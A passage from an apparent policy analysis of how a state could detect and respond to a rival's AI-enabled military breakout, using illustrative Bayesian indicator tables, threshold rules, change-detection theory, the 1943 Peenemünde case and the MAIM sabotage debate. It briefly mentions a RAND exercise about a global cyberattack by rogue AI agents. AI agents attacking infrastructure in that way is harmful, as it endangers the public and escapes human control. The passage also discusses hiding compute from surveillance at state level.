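Vaynman and Volpe also supply the main objection, because they expect AI to make conversion quicker and harder to see. Forces in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh quickly turned commercial drones into weapons. With AI, Vaynman and Volpe think such conversions could take hours instead of months, since much of the work would be retraining a model. They also describe a self-steering cargo ship that would still look like any other cargo ship after a navy fitted it with missile launchers. A rival could therefore finish converting a civilian product before anyone noticed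 it had started. However, the estimate of hours applies to existing products, and a new hypersonic glider would still need test flights.

### Production and deployment

The systemic shift that Mitre described would come from adoption at scale, which implies that analysts should watch factories and military units. Even Hendrycks and colleagues accept that adoption will help determine national strength. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and the country's AI industry care more about efficient models, adoption and AI in the physical world than about AGI. He was describing the economy in general, but a country with those priorities might break out by putting an ordinary model into an enormous number of cheap weapons, which an analyst waiting for record test scores would miss.

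Deployed weapons can also be easier to identify. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets similarly. By the 1970s, Vaynman and Volpe write, they were putting the missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground. Outsiders could then easily tell the two apart. But a silo is evidence that a force is nearly ready, and by then it may be too late to build a defence.

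### The stages compared

The table below starts from a 5 per cent prior and treats each stage's sign as the analyst's only evidence. The warning times come from the fast hardware case described earlier, with its 12-month response lag. All the figures are illustrative.

| Stage | Chance of seeing the sign in a breakout | Chance of seeing it otherwise | Probability of a breakout after the sign | Usable warning time (months) |
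|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model capability | 0.95 | 0.80 | 5.9% | Not counted |
| Automated research | 0.90 | 0.50 | 8.7% | 36 |
| Conversion into weapon designs | 0.60 | 0.10 | 24% | 30 |
| Factory retooling | 0.80 | 0.05 | 46% | 18 |
| Training and deployment | 0.90 | 0.02 | 70% | 0 |

Suppose again that countermeasures take 24 months, also an illustrative figure. A sign of automated research leaves plenty of time, but more than nine in ten alarms based on it would be false. About half the alarms based on a sign of retooling would be correct, but the countermeasures would be ready six months late. Conversion is the first stage on the hardware route that is both informative and early enough.

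The design sign is still a poor alarm. In 1,000 illustrative cases, 50 of them breakouts, it would appear in 30 breakouts and 95 other cases. It would miss the other 20 breakouts, 40 per cent of the total. Not seeing the sign would lower the probability of a breakout only from 5 per cent to about 2.3 per cent, so a quiet test range is not very reassuring.

If the sign appears six months into the design stage, 24 of the illustrative 30 months remain, which is exactly how long the countermeasures take. A later sign would leave too little time to complete them.

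### How far the answer depends on one number

The least certain figure in the table may be the 10 per cent chance of seeing the design sign when there is no breakout. Ordinary weapons programmes will probably use more AI design tools, like the Chinese one for bearings, every year. If the sign appeared in 30 per cent of innocent cases instead of 10 (again illustrative), seeing it would raise the probability of a breakout only to 9.5 per cent, hardly more than a sign of automated research would. Retooling would then be the first informative stage, but it leaves too little time, so no stage on the hardware route would meet both requirements.

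The case for watching conversion depends on how often ordinary weapons work would set off the indicator, which nobody appears to have measured. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists the visibility and breakout time of dangerous AI activities among its open questions. A state could begin to estimate this rate by counting how often its own and its allies' weapons laboratories would have set off the indicator in an ordinary year. It could also narrow the indicator, for instance by counting only prototypes whose shape or engine changed between flights, but this would miss more breakouts as well as reduce false alarms.

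### The software route

The software route may leave no usable warning time at any stage. In the earlier illustrative case, even a sign on the first day of the ten-month programme led to a warning two months too late, so a more reliable sign would not help.

Even the new model might be kept secret. *China's Mythos Moment*, from ChinaTalk, describes three scenarios for a Chinese model in the class of Claude Mythos. In one, laboratories and ministries keep the model to themselves and everyone else hears only rumours.

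The best early sign for an American analyst may then come from American laboratories. AISI estimated that Chinese models trail American ones on hacking tasks by roughly four to seven months. Suppose China starts the ten-month programme as soon as its own models reach a given level. If Washington started its 12-month response when an American model first reached that level, it would finish two to five months before China fielded the capability, instead of two months after. The American model's performance shows what China may soon be able to do but not what it intends, so it cannot raise the 5 per cent. The method would fail if a Chinese laboratory were ahead.

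### Combining signs from successive stages

An ordinary new drone from a country with good AI laboratories could produce all five signs in the table, because engineers have to design it, a factory has to make it and soldiers have to learn to use it. It would therefore be a serious mistake for an analyst who saw all five to treat them as independent, which would raise the illustrative probability from 5 per cent to 99.8 per cent.

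Multiplying the table's ratios for conversion and retooling can overstate the probability of a breakout, because the two signs are related. After the design sign, the illustrative probability is 24 per cent. Retooling appears in 5 per cent of innocent cases overall, but it must be more common among those where engineers have already designed a weapon. If it appears in 20 per cent of those cases, and still in 80 per cent of breakouts, the two signs together give a probability of about 56 per cent. Multiplying the table's ratios would give 83 per cent. Retooling is still a useful sign, but much of the increase it seems to add reflects only the normal progress of a weapons programme.

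Better corroboration would be a sign that an ordinary programme would not show, such as an unusually short gap between stages. In the earlier illustrative timetable, conversion took 36 months at the traditional pace and 12 with AI, so bulk factory orders one year after design began would be more suspicious than orders after three years. This comparison will become less useful as AI speeds up ordinary programmes too, and analysts would have to keep updating their estimate of a normal gap.

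A state can also use several sources to watch the same stage. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international limits on AI, concludes that independent methods together are more likely to find a data centre than any one of them. If a state had two independent ways of watching weapon design, each with the chances in the table, at least one would give the sign in 84 per cent of breakouts, and missed breakouts would fall from 40 per cent to 16. But at least one would also give the sign in 19 per cent of cases without a breakout, so the probability of a breakout when at least one gave it would be 19 per cent, down from 24 per cent with a single method. If both gave the sign, the probability would be about 65 per cent. These figures are also illustrative.

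### How deception would change the table

A rival can hide the signs of a breakout, causing missed warnings, or fake them when no breakout is under way, causing false alarms. In the table, either halving the chance of seeing the design sign in a breakout or doubling the chance of seeing it otherwise lowers the illustrative probability of a breakout after the sign from 24 per cent to about 14.

Computing power is easier to hide than the size of modern data centres suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten measure sites by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power. Satellites can usually find sites of 10,000 chips or more, which draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same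 kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owners are actively hiding them.

A hidden site with 10,000 chips, the bottom of that range, could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about 12 days if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed. At that speed, training Grok 3, which scores about the same, would take the site nearly three years. Better algorithms therefore make models cheaper and easier to train in secret.

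Chip records only loosely limit how large a secret site could be. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a reader's comment on *Plan A*, the group's proposal for slowing AI development by agreement. That range assumes that the two countries have a deal and that China spends a year preparing before the deal starts.

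A rival that hid its program by using less computing would also slow its research. AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in computing for research would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with a range of 3.5 to eight. At six times slower, the illustrative six months of automated research would take three years. The watching state would gain 30 months without knowing it, so it would benefit only if it was already preparing without a specific warning.

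Factories and brigades are harder to hide than chips. Suppose concealment halves the chance of seeing each of the first three signs during a breakout, but reduces the chance for each of the last two by a quarter. The chances of seeing each sign when there is no breakout stay the same. These figures are again illustrative.

| Stage | Chance of seeing the sign in a breakout | Probability of a breakout after the sign | Breakouts missed |
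|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model capability | 0.475 | 3.0% | 52.5% |
| Automated research | 0.45 | 4.5% | 55% |
| Conversion into weapon designs | 0.30 | 14% | 70% |
| Factory retooling | 0.60 | 39% | 40% |
| Training and deployment | 0.675 | 64% | 32.5% |

For an analyst who expects deception, the first two signs now count slightly against a breakout, because a rival with something to hide is less likely to show them than an ordinary competitor is. That analyst should therefore not be alarmed when a Chinese company releases a very capable model with a detailed technical report. The order of the stages by probability stays the same, but watching for conversion now misses more than two-thirds of breakouts. Retooling becomes the earliest fairly reliable sign, but it leaves only 18 months for countermeasures that need 24.

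Early-stage signs are the cheapest to fake, because a state can invent research papers or computer orders for little money, while a fake munitions plant requires actual construction. It is less clear whether a rival would want to fake progress. AI Frontiers predicts that a state that fears sabotage will spread disinformation understating its progress. A weaker state might instead exaggerate its progress to deter an attack.

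Human sources could reveal some of what a rival conceals. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will flood the information environment with noise and disinformation, which will make human agents more important. They would probably help most with conversion, because an engineer in a design bureau knows what a prototype is for, which satellite images and tenders often cannot show. A rival could send a false informant, so an agency would still want to check the engineer's account against activity at the test range.

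## Where to set the warning thresholds

A warning threshold is the probability of a breakout at which a given response becomes worthwhile, so each response needs its own threshold. For example, the illustrative probability of a breakout after a sign of weapon design is 24 per cent. That is easily high enough to justify photographing a test range more often, but far too low to justify attacking a laboratory.

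### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability of a breakout. If there is no breakout, a response wastes money or does harm, and F stands for that cost. If there is one, the response prevents part of the damage, and M stands for the loss avoided, minus what the response itself cost. On average, responding costs (1 − p) × F and saves p × M, so it is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

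p > F ÷ (F + M)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of F, the harm a mistaken response would do, to M, the harm a justified response would prevent. Leaders can judge whether F is, say, a third of M without putting a figure on the harm of a lost war. It is easy to overstate M by counting all the damage a breakout would do instead of only the damage this particular response would prevent.

The table applies the rule to four responses. The ratios are illustrative, and the probabilities in the last column come from the previous section's comparison of the stages.

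| Response | Example | F:M | Threshold | First sign that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More collection | Give test ranges more satellite time and analysts | 1:50 | 2% | None needed, because the prior is already 5% |
| Hedging | Order the slowest parts of a countermeasure early | 1:9 | 10% | Conversion into weapon designs (24%) |
| Crash countermeasure programme | Build new defences against drones at wartime speed | 1:3 | 25% | Factory retooling (46%) |
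| Coercive action | Threaten force or sabotage data centres | 4:1 | 80% | None, because the highest probability is 70% |

Signs from the first two stages change very little. A sign of frontier model capability raises the illustrative probability to 5.9 per cent, and a sign of automated research raises it to 8.7 per cent. Both figures are below the 10 per cent at which hedging becomes worthwhile, and collecting more intelligence was already worthwhile at 5 per cent. A powerful new Chinese model should therefore not, by itself, lead Washington to do more than watch closely.

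A sign of weapon design justifies hedging but falls one percentage point short of the threshold for a crash programme. That one-point gap means little, because the result depends on the analyst's prior. An analyst with a prior of 10 per cent instead of 5 would reach 40 per cent after seeing the same sign, and one with a prior of 2 per cent would reach 11. All three analysts would support hedging, but only the one who began at 10 per cent would support a crash programme. When nobody knows the right prior, analysts can therefore agree more easily on hedging than on a crash programme.

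A sign of retooling puts the probability of a breakout at 46 per cent, which is high enough to justify the crash programme. In the fast hardware case, however, it leaves only 18 months for countermeasures that take 24. If finishing six months late halved the loss avoided, the threshold would rise from 25 to 40 per cent, so the programme would still be worth starting. It would be better to do the first six months of work as a hedge after the design sign, so that the remaining work would just fit into the 18 months.

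In the previous section's 1,000 illustrative cases, the design sign appeared in 30 breakouts and 95 other cases, so about three-quarters of that hedging would be unnecessary. At a ratio of 1:9, hedging every time would still be a good policy, because it would save 270 units and waste 95.

Even a sign of training and deployment raises the probability only to 70 per cent, which is below the threshold for coercive action. One more independent sign with a likelihood ratio of 1.7 would take it past 80 per cent. By then, however, the weapons would have left the factory, and sabotaging a laboratory would prevent very little. M would therefore be smaller, and the threshold for sabotage higher.

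The rule compares responding now with never responding, but a government can often wait. If a flight test next month will settle the question and a month's delay would do little harm, waiting may be better even above the threshold. This applies most to actions that can't be undone, such as an attack, and less to those that can, such as an order for missile parts that a ministry could later cancel.

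Analysts should estimate p, but F and M depend on what a country is prepared to lose, which is a political judgment. Leaders should set the ratios in advance, because in a crisis they could easily choose numbers that support what they already want to do.

### Several levels instead of one alarm

A government with a single alarm level would have to use it for all four responses. If the level were 50 per cent, the alarm would first sound at deployment, which would leave no usable warning time in the fast hardware case. If it were 5 per cent, the alarm would always be on, because the prior is already 5 per cent.

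Setting a warning threshold involves the conflict between time and certainty that Proctor finds in all warning. Using several warning levels reduces this conflict, because analysts can ask for a response that takes few resources while the evidence is weak.

Proctor divides warning into four functions that inform different decisions. Exploratory warning informs strategy and resource allocation, so it fits the 2 per cent threshold for collecting more intelligence. Transition warning supports prepared plans, so it covers hedging and the crash programme. Dynamic warning begins once a crisis is under way, when commanders need places and times more than probabilities. It informs detailed moves, such as getting aircraft away from an island base before the drones arrive.

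The remaining function, explicit warning, runs alongside the others and means taking the message to a particular person with the authority to act. Proctor does not count a line at the end of a routine report, which he regards as mostly insurance against later blame. Each threshold should therefore have a named owner. The head of an intelligence agency might be able to order more collection, while only a president could order coercive action. Proctor also wants the messenger to prompt a decision without recommending one, which fits a system where politicians set F and M.

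Analysts could warn each time their assessment shifts, or only when it crosses a threshold. According to Proctor, frequent warnings make leaders stop listening, while rare ones can make them think nobody is watching. Four thresholds would give leaders more frequent warnings than one, and a short regular note could confirm that none had been crossed since the last report.

The system also needs a way to lower the warning level. Proctor warns of the strain of keeping forces on high alert for weeks while a threat seems imminent. A response could expire after six months unless leaders renewed it on fresh evidence. Each level needs an agreed response, which the critical score in the KGB's VRYAN model apparently lacked.

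### How false alarms add up

Even good indicators produce many false alarms when a list contains enough of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten independent indicators has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in a year without a breakout. The chance that none appears is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent, so analysts who sound the alarm whenever any indicator appears have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm that year. With 28 such indicators, the number in the tables for the five stages, the chance would be about 76 per cent.

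Making each indicator stricter is not practical. Cutting the yearly chance of a false alarm from the whole list of ten to 5 per cent would require each indicator to appear by accident only about once in 200 years. Nobody has records of Chinese drone testing that could confirm such a low rate.

Analysts could instead wait for two indicators in the same year. That would reduce the yearly chance of a false alarm from 40 per cent to about 9. But if each indicator had a 20 per cent chance of appearing in a year with a breakout, the chance of detecting the breakout that year would fall from 89 per cent to 62.

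It is better to update the probability of a breakout using the whole list, including the indicators that collectors looked for and did not find. The table shows this update for the same ten indicators, starting from a 5 per cent prior.

| Indicators seen, out of ten | Probability of a breakout | Most costly response justified |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.3% | More collection |
| Two | 18% | Hedging |
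| Three | 50% | Crash countermeasure programme |

If one indicator appears and nine are absent, the probability falls slightly, because the absences together outweigh it. An officer who reported only the indicator that appeared, with its likelihood ratio of 4, would lead others to think the probability had risen to 17 per cent.

The calculation works only if the indicators are independent. If one innocent cause could trigger three of them at once, a year with no breakout could produce the result in the bottom row of the table.

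### Why fewer false alarms mean later detection

Demanding more evidence reduces false alarms but delays true ones. Statisticians study this trade-off in quickest detection problems, in which the pattern of a stream of observations, such as monthly reports from a test range, changes at an unknown time. The observer tries to notice the change quickly without raising too many alarms beforehand.

Gary Lorden produced the first theory of the worst case in 1971, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. He measured false alarms by the average time before one occurs when nothing has changed. The false alarm rate is one divided by that time (tutorial, *Quickest Change Detection*, 2012), so an average of ten years gives a rate of 0.1 a year.

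A method called CUSUM detects a change with close to the shortest possible delay when false alarms are rare. The analyst adds the logarithm of each observation's likelihood ratio to a running total. The total rises in suspicious months and falls in quiet ones, but the analyst resets it to zero whenever it would go negative, so that years of calm can't hide a recent change. The analyst raises the alarm when the total reaches a level chosen in advance.

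For rare false alarms, the delay is approximately

delay = ln(time between false alarms) ÷ information per observation

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and both times are numbers of observations. Information per observation is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio once the change has happened. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the method to language models that start making things up, explains that each observation after the change adds a certain amount of evidence on average, and the analyst has to collect enough to match the logarithm of the time between false alarms.

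Suppose that a sign appears in 40 per cent of months during a breakout and in 10 per cent of ordinary months. The information per month is then

0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.9) = about 0.31

The next table gives the resulting delay in months, assuming each extra source is independent and equally informative. The figures are illustrative, and those in the top row are especially rough because the formula works best when false alarms are rare.

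| Average time between false alarms | One source | Two sources | Three sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 10 years | 15.4 | 7.7 | 5.1 |
| 100 years | 22.8 | 11.4 | 7.6 |

In the fast hardware case, the watching state can spend six months gathering evidence after conversion begins, assuming this time is added to its 12-month response lag. With one source, the warning would come too late even if the state tolerated a false alarm every year, but with three sources it would come in time with only one false alarm every ten years.

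Adding a second source saves slightly more time than accepting ten times as many false alarms. A state worried about being late should therefore try to improve its collection before lowering its thresholds.

Concealment lengthens the delay before a warning. If the rival hid its work well enough to halve the sign's frequency during a breakout, from 40 to 20 per cent of months, each month of observation would provide about a seventh as much information. With one source and one false alarm every ten years, the delay would grow from 15 months to almost nine years. Statisticians have begun to study such opponents, for example in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026).

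The formula also assumes that the pattern changes all at once and that the analyst knows how often the sign appears before and after the change. A rival might build up gradually, and analysts watching for a breakout would know neither frequency well. They would also be watching dozens of indicators without knowing which would change first, a problem closer to those in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026). Real delays would probably be longer than those in the table.

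### The rocket alarm of May 1943

An alarm about a real threat can also come too early. In spring 1943, a British intelligence section correctly read early reports as evidence of a long-range German rocket and raised the alarm. By May, according to Reginald Jones's lecture *Scientific Intelligence*, many people believed that 80-ton rockets with 10-ton warheads would hit London within weeks. The first rockets came about 16 months later, in September 1944. British rocket experts had supplied the 80-ton estimate. Jones's own section predicted a 12-ton rocket with a one-ton warhead, and he says none of its figures for the rocket was more than 10 per cent out.

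Jones's section had the same early reports but told only a few senior officers that it was investigating. He thought nobody yet knew enough to take countermeasures, and that the right course was to "seek fresh facts". The section arranged for aircraft to photograph the research station at Peenemünde, and agents joined its foreign workforce. One photograph clearly showed a large rocket. Some British experts, who had thought such a rocket impractical, called it a hoax meant to distract from something more important.

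Jones answered them with a circular about petrol coupons that a clerk in the German Air Ministry had sent to the air force's experimental stations, apparently listing them in order of importance. Peenemünde came above several stations that the British already knew to be important, so the Germans were unlikely to be using it as bait for bombers. The circular was also hard to dismiss as deception because the clerk could hardly have expected the British to read it.

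On the night of 17 August 1943, British bombers attacked Peenemünde. Jones says the raid killed the chief jet designer and burned the production drawings just as they were ready to go to industry. The Germans then moved rocket production underground and experimental work to Poland. Jones estimates that the raid delayed the rocket by several months.

The alarm of May 1943 was right that Germany was building a rocket but wrong about when it would arrive and how much damage it could do. If the damage a response could prevent (M) was proportional to the warhead's weight, the mistaken estimate of that weight made M look ten times too large. A response with an apparent ratio of 1:3 would then seem worthwhile at a probability of 25 per cent, when its true threshold was 77 per cent. An analyst who considers only the probability can therefore recommend a response far out of proportion to the threat.

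Jones's section responded to the first reports by collecting more intelligence, and waited for better evidence before recommending anything larger, which is close to a system of graded thresholds. His account favours his own section, though, and the early alarm was not necessarily a complete mistake, since it may have helped win support for the raid. Britain was already at war, so a mistaken raid would have wasted aircraft and lives but would not have started a war.

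### Preventive sabotage

Such an attack has much worse consequences in peacetime, but some strategists still want to make the threat of sabotage a standing policy. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that if one state made a bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, by methods that could range from secretly spoiling a training run to destroying a data centre. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and hope the threat alone would deter such bids.

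Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that the United States and China can't observe each other's AI work reliably enough to count on warning of a breakout. Research is spread over many companies and sites, and a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before a rival understood it. Spying could also cause a confrontation, because a state that breaks into a laboratory to judge its progress looks much like one that wants to steal the model. If each side knew that the other might attack on poor evidence, each would have a reason to attack first.

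Much of the danger comes from how leaders estimate M. If they believed that justified sabotage would avoid a loss nine times as large as the cost of a mistaken attack, the threshold would fall from 80 per cent to 10 per cent, and the design sign would be enough to meet it. In the 1,000 illustrative cases, attacking whenever that sign appeared would lead to 125 attacks, 95 of them on countries that were not attempting a breakout. A ratio of 1:9 would be very hard to justify when the rival has nuclear weapons, because F would have to include the risk of nuclear war. But leaders who thought they were about to lose their country might still believe that ratio was right.

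Hendrycks and Khoja, replying to Arnold, agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race for superintelligence rather than their own policy. In their view, states that fear a rival's project will be tempted to attack it whether or not anyone has written a doctrine. Their version of the policy would add agreed steps of escalation, talks about red lines, and ways for each side to verify what the other is doing. They say a rival's intentions would become clearer if it kept going despite smaller interventions and refused to negotiate.

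Small steps fit the threshold rule, because delaying a training run by a week should have a much smaller F than bombing a data centre. Weaker evidence could therefore justify a delay, although the rival might not distinguish between the two. Verification would help more, because each inspection inside a data centre would reveal far more than a satellite photograph. But Hendrycks and Khoja do not show that states can already see well enough to justify an attack. Their main red line is fully autonomous AI research, and in the illustrative table a sign of automated research raises the probability of a military breakout to only 8.7 per cent. They would answer that such research is dangerous enough in itself to justify disruption, whatever the rival meant to do with it.

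Critics also say that a deterrent threat needs a clear trigger. MIRI includes a clearly communicated red line in its basic account of deterrence, and Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that a nuclear attack serves as that line in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that vague lines can work too. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison supports them only in part, because everyone notices when a power grid fails, but a state could run autonomous research for months without its rivals knowing.

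Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence would not be reliable enough to justify starting a war. A rival that reached superintelligence before the attack could also prevent it. Mazarr and two colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

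Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, with no single moment when one side could impose its will. If he is right, waiting for better evidence is much safer than Hendrycks and Khoja think. He accepts that a sudden threshold would change this, and that leaders may act rashly if they merely believe one is near. A watching state can't know in advance which view is right, so it would be unwise to adopt a policy that works only if progress is sudden.

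### How players handled an early report

RAND's Two Moonshots exercise gives some idea of how officials might react to a report from the start of the sequence. Predd and colleagues ran it six times, with a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor. Players first received American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted direct government support. Each session lasted two hours, according to Girven, also of RAND.

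Players first had to decide whether the technical claims were credible. A 12-month deadline means little unless someone can judge whether the money, chips and methods would be enough to meet it. The players wanted the government to be able to judge this quickly, and to assess whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage. Their estimates of how much time was left depended on how they defined AGI.

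The players' proposals differed mostly because they disagreed about the stakes. Those who thought the first country would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive responses that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed up American work. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. In the rule's terms, the players disagreed about F and M at least as much as about p, so more intelligence on Chinese laboratories would not have settled all of their arguments.

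Players often suggested investing in American AI companies, relaxing energy rules and giving laboratories access to sensitive government data. The first two are close to hedging, and the government could reverse much of the spending. Sharing classified data would be harder to reverse because the companies' staff would still know what they had read.

The players' intelligence report concerned a programme to build AGI, not a weapon, so under the illustrative figures it would justify more collection and perhaps some hedging. Bypassing normal procedures would shorten the response lag, but it would also exclude some of the people who might notice a false alarm. A government could save the same time by agreeing in advance which procedures it can drop for hedging and which it must keep for coercive action.

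Six runs of a two-hour game can't predict what a real cabinet would do. Players knew they were in an exercise about AGI, so they probably took the report more seriously than busy ministers would. Ministers might also hesitate longer over a response that could start a real war.

Coercive action on the software route would also require knowing whom to coerce. In another RAND exercise, players had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and Predd and colleagues found that a key need was to identify who was behind it.

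### Resilience that does not depend on warning

A government can also prepare in ways that do not depend on a correct warning. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an opponent's fast-changing military AI. Their strategy draws on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and it aims neither to win the AGI race nor to slow it down. It is meant to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes, so it does not require analysts to identify the critical moment in China.

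Some measures would be worth their cost even if no breakout ever came. Repairing software flaws in a power company's network, for example, also protects it from criminals. For such a measure, F is zero or less, so the threshold rule sets the threshold at zero and the government should act without waiting for any sign. The American push to replace vulnerable encryption sooner is similar, because the weaknesses are real whether or not China has found them. Such measures may be the only option on the software route, where even the earliest sign may come too late.

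Resilience also makes it safer to wait for better evidence. If resilience halved the loss that coercive action could avoid, the illustrative ratio would rise from 4:1 to 8:1 and the threshold from 80 per cent to 89. Leaders who expected to survive a surprise would have less reason to attack on a doubtful report. Mazarr similarly argues that confidence in society's ability to withstand an AI-enabled attack reduces the temptation to start a preventive war.

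Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. All these writers work with RAND, and Mueller and Mazarr wrote an earlier critique of MAIM with Iskander Rehman, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

Resilience has limits, because many protective measures cost money that a government would not otherwise spend, and it can't prepare for every possible weapon. A general programme might improve air defences but leave submarines exposed to a new kind of sensor. Warning would still help a government decide which defences to expand first.

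The two camps also disagree about data centres. Frelinger and Mueller want the American AI industry to be hard to disrupt, and Mazarr suggests dispersing, hiding and hardening its sites. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, because their form of deterrence works only while each side can disrupt the other's projects. A Chinese analyst might well read a new underground data centre in Nevada as preparation for an American breakout. Backup power for hospitals and spare radios for army headquarters would cause much less alarm, so a government could provide those first.
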